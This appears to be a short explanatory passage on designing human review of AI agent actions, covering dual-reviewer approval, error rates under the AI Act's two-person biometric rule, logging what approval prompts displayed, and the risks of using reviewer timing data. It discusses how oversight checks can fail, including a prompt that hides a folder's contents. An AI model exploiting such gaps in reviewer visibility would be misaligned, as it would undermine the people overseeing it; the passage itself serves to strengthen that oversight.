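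Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If they fear the same manager, they may make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer should come from another team if possible. Being checked can also make reviewers afraid to disagree with colleagues. An employer could reduce this fear by investigating disagreements without assuming that the first reviewer was wrong. The evidence that second reviews would improve the oversight of AI agents is still indirect.

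Under the AI Act, a deployer may in most cases act on a remote biometric identification only after two people have separately confirmed it. This guards against wrongful approvals, but one reviewer's rejection blocks the action, and nobody has to check that rejection. If two neutral reviewers made independent mistakes and both had to approve a proposal, wrongful approvals would fall from 16% to about 3% of harmful proposals, while wrongful rejections would rise from 16% to about 29% of harmless ones.

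The employer can also log what reviewers saw and for how long. Someone who approves a 40-line script in one second almost certainly didn't read it. A log of the display can protect reviewers too. At Three Mile Island, the operators turned off the pumps because the control panel misleadingly showed a full tank. A record of the panel would have included that reading, which a list of their actions would have left out. If an approval prompt showed the name "old_results" but not its contents, the log would show that even a careful reader could not have known about the measurements.

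Timing data is much easier to misuse. An experienced developer may need only two seconds to recognise a harmless command, and would have to wait needlessly if managers treated speed as negligence. Extra time also doesn't guarantee better answers, as Almog's online workers showed. Detailed logs could also discourage people from opening a folder if they expect to be blamed for whatever was in it. An employer could keep the display log for every decision but report timing only for whole teams. Managers would then notice if everyone was rushing on Friday afternoons, and no individual would gain by leaving a prompt open.
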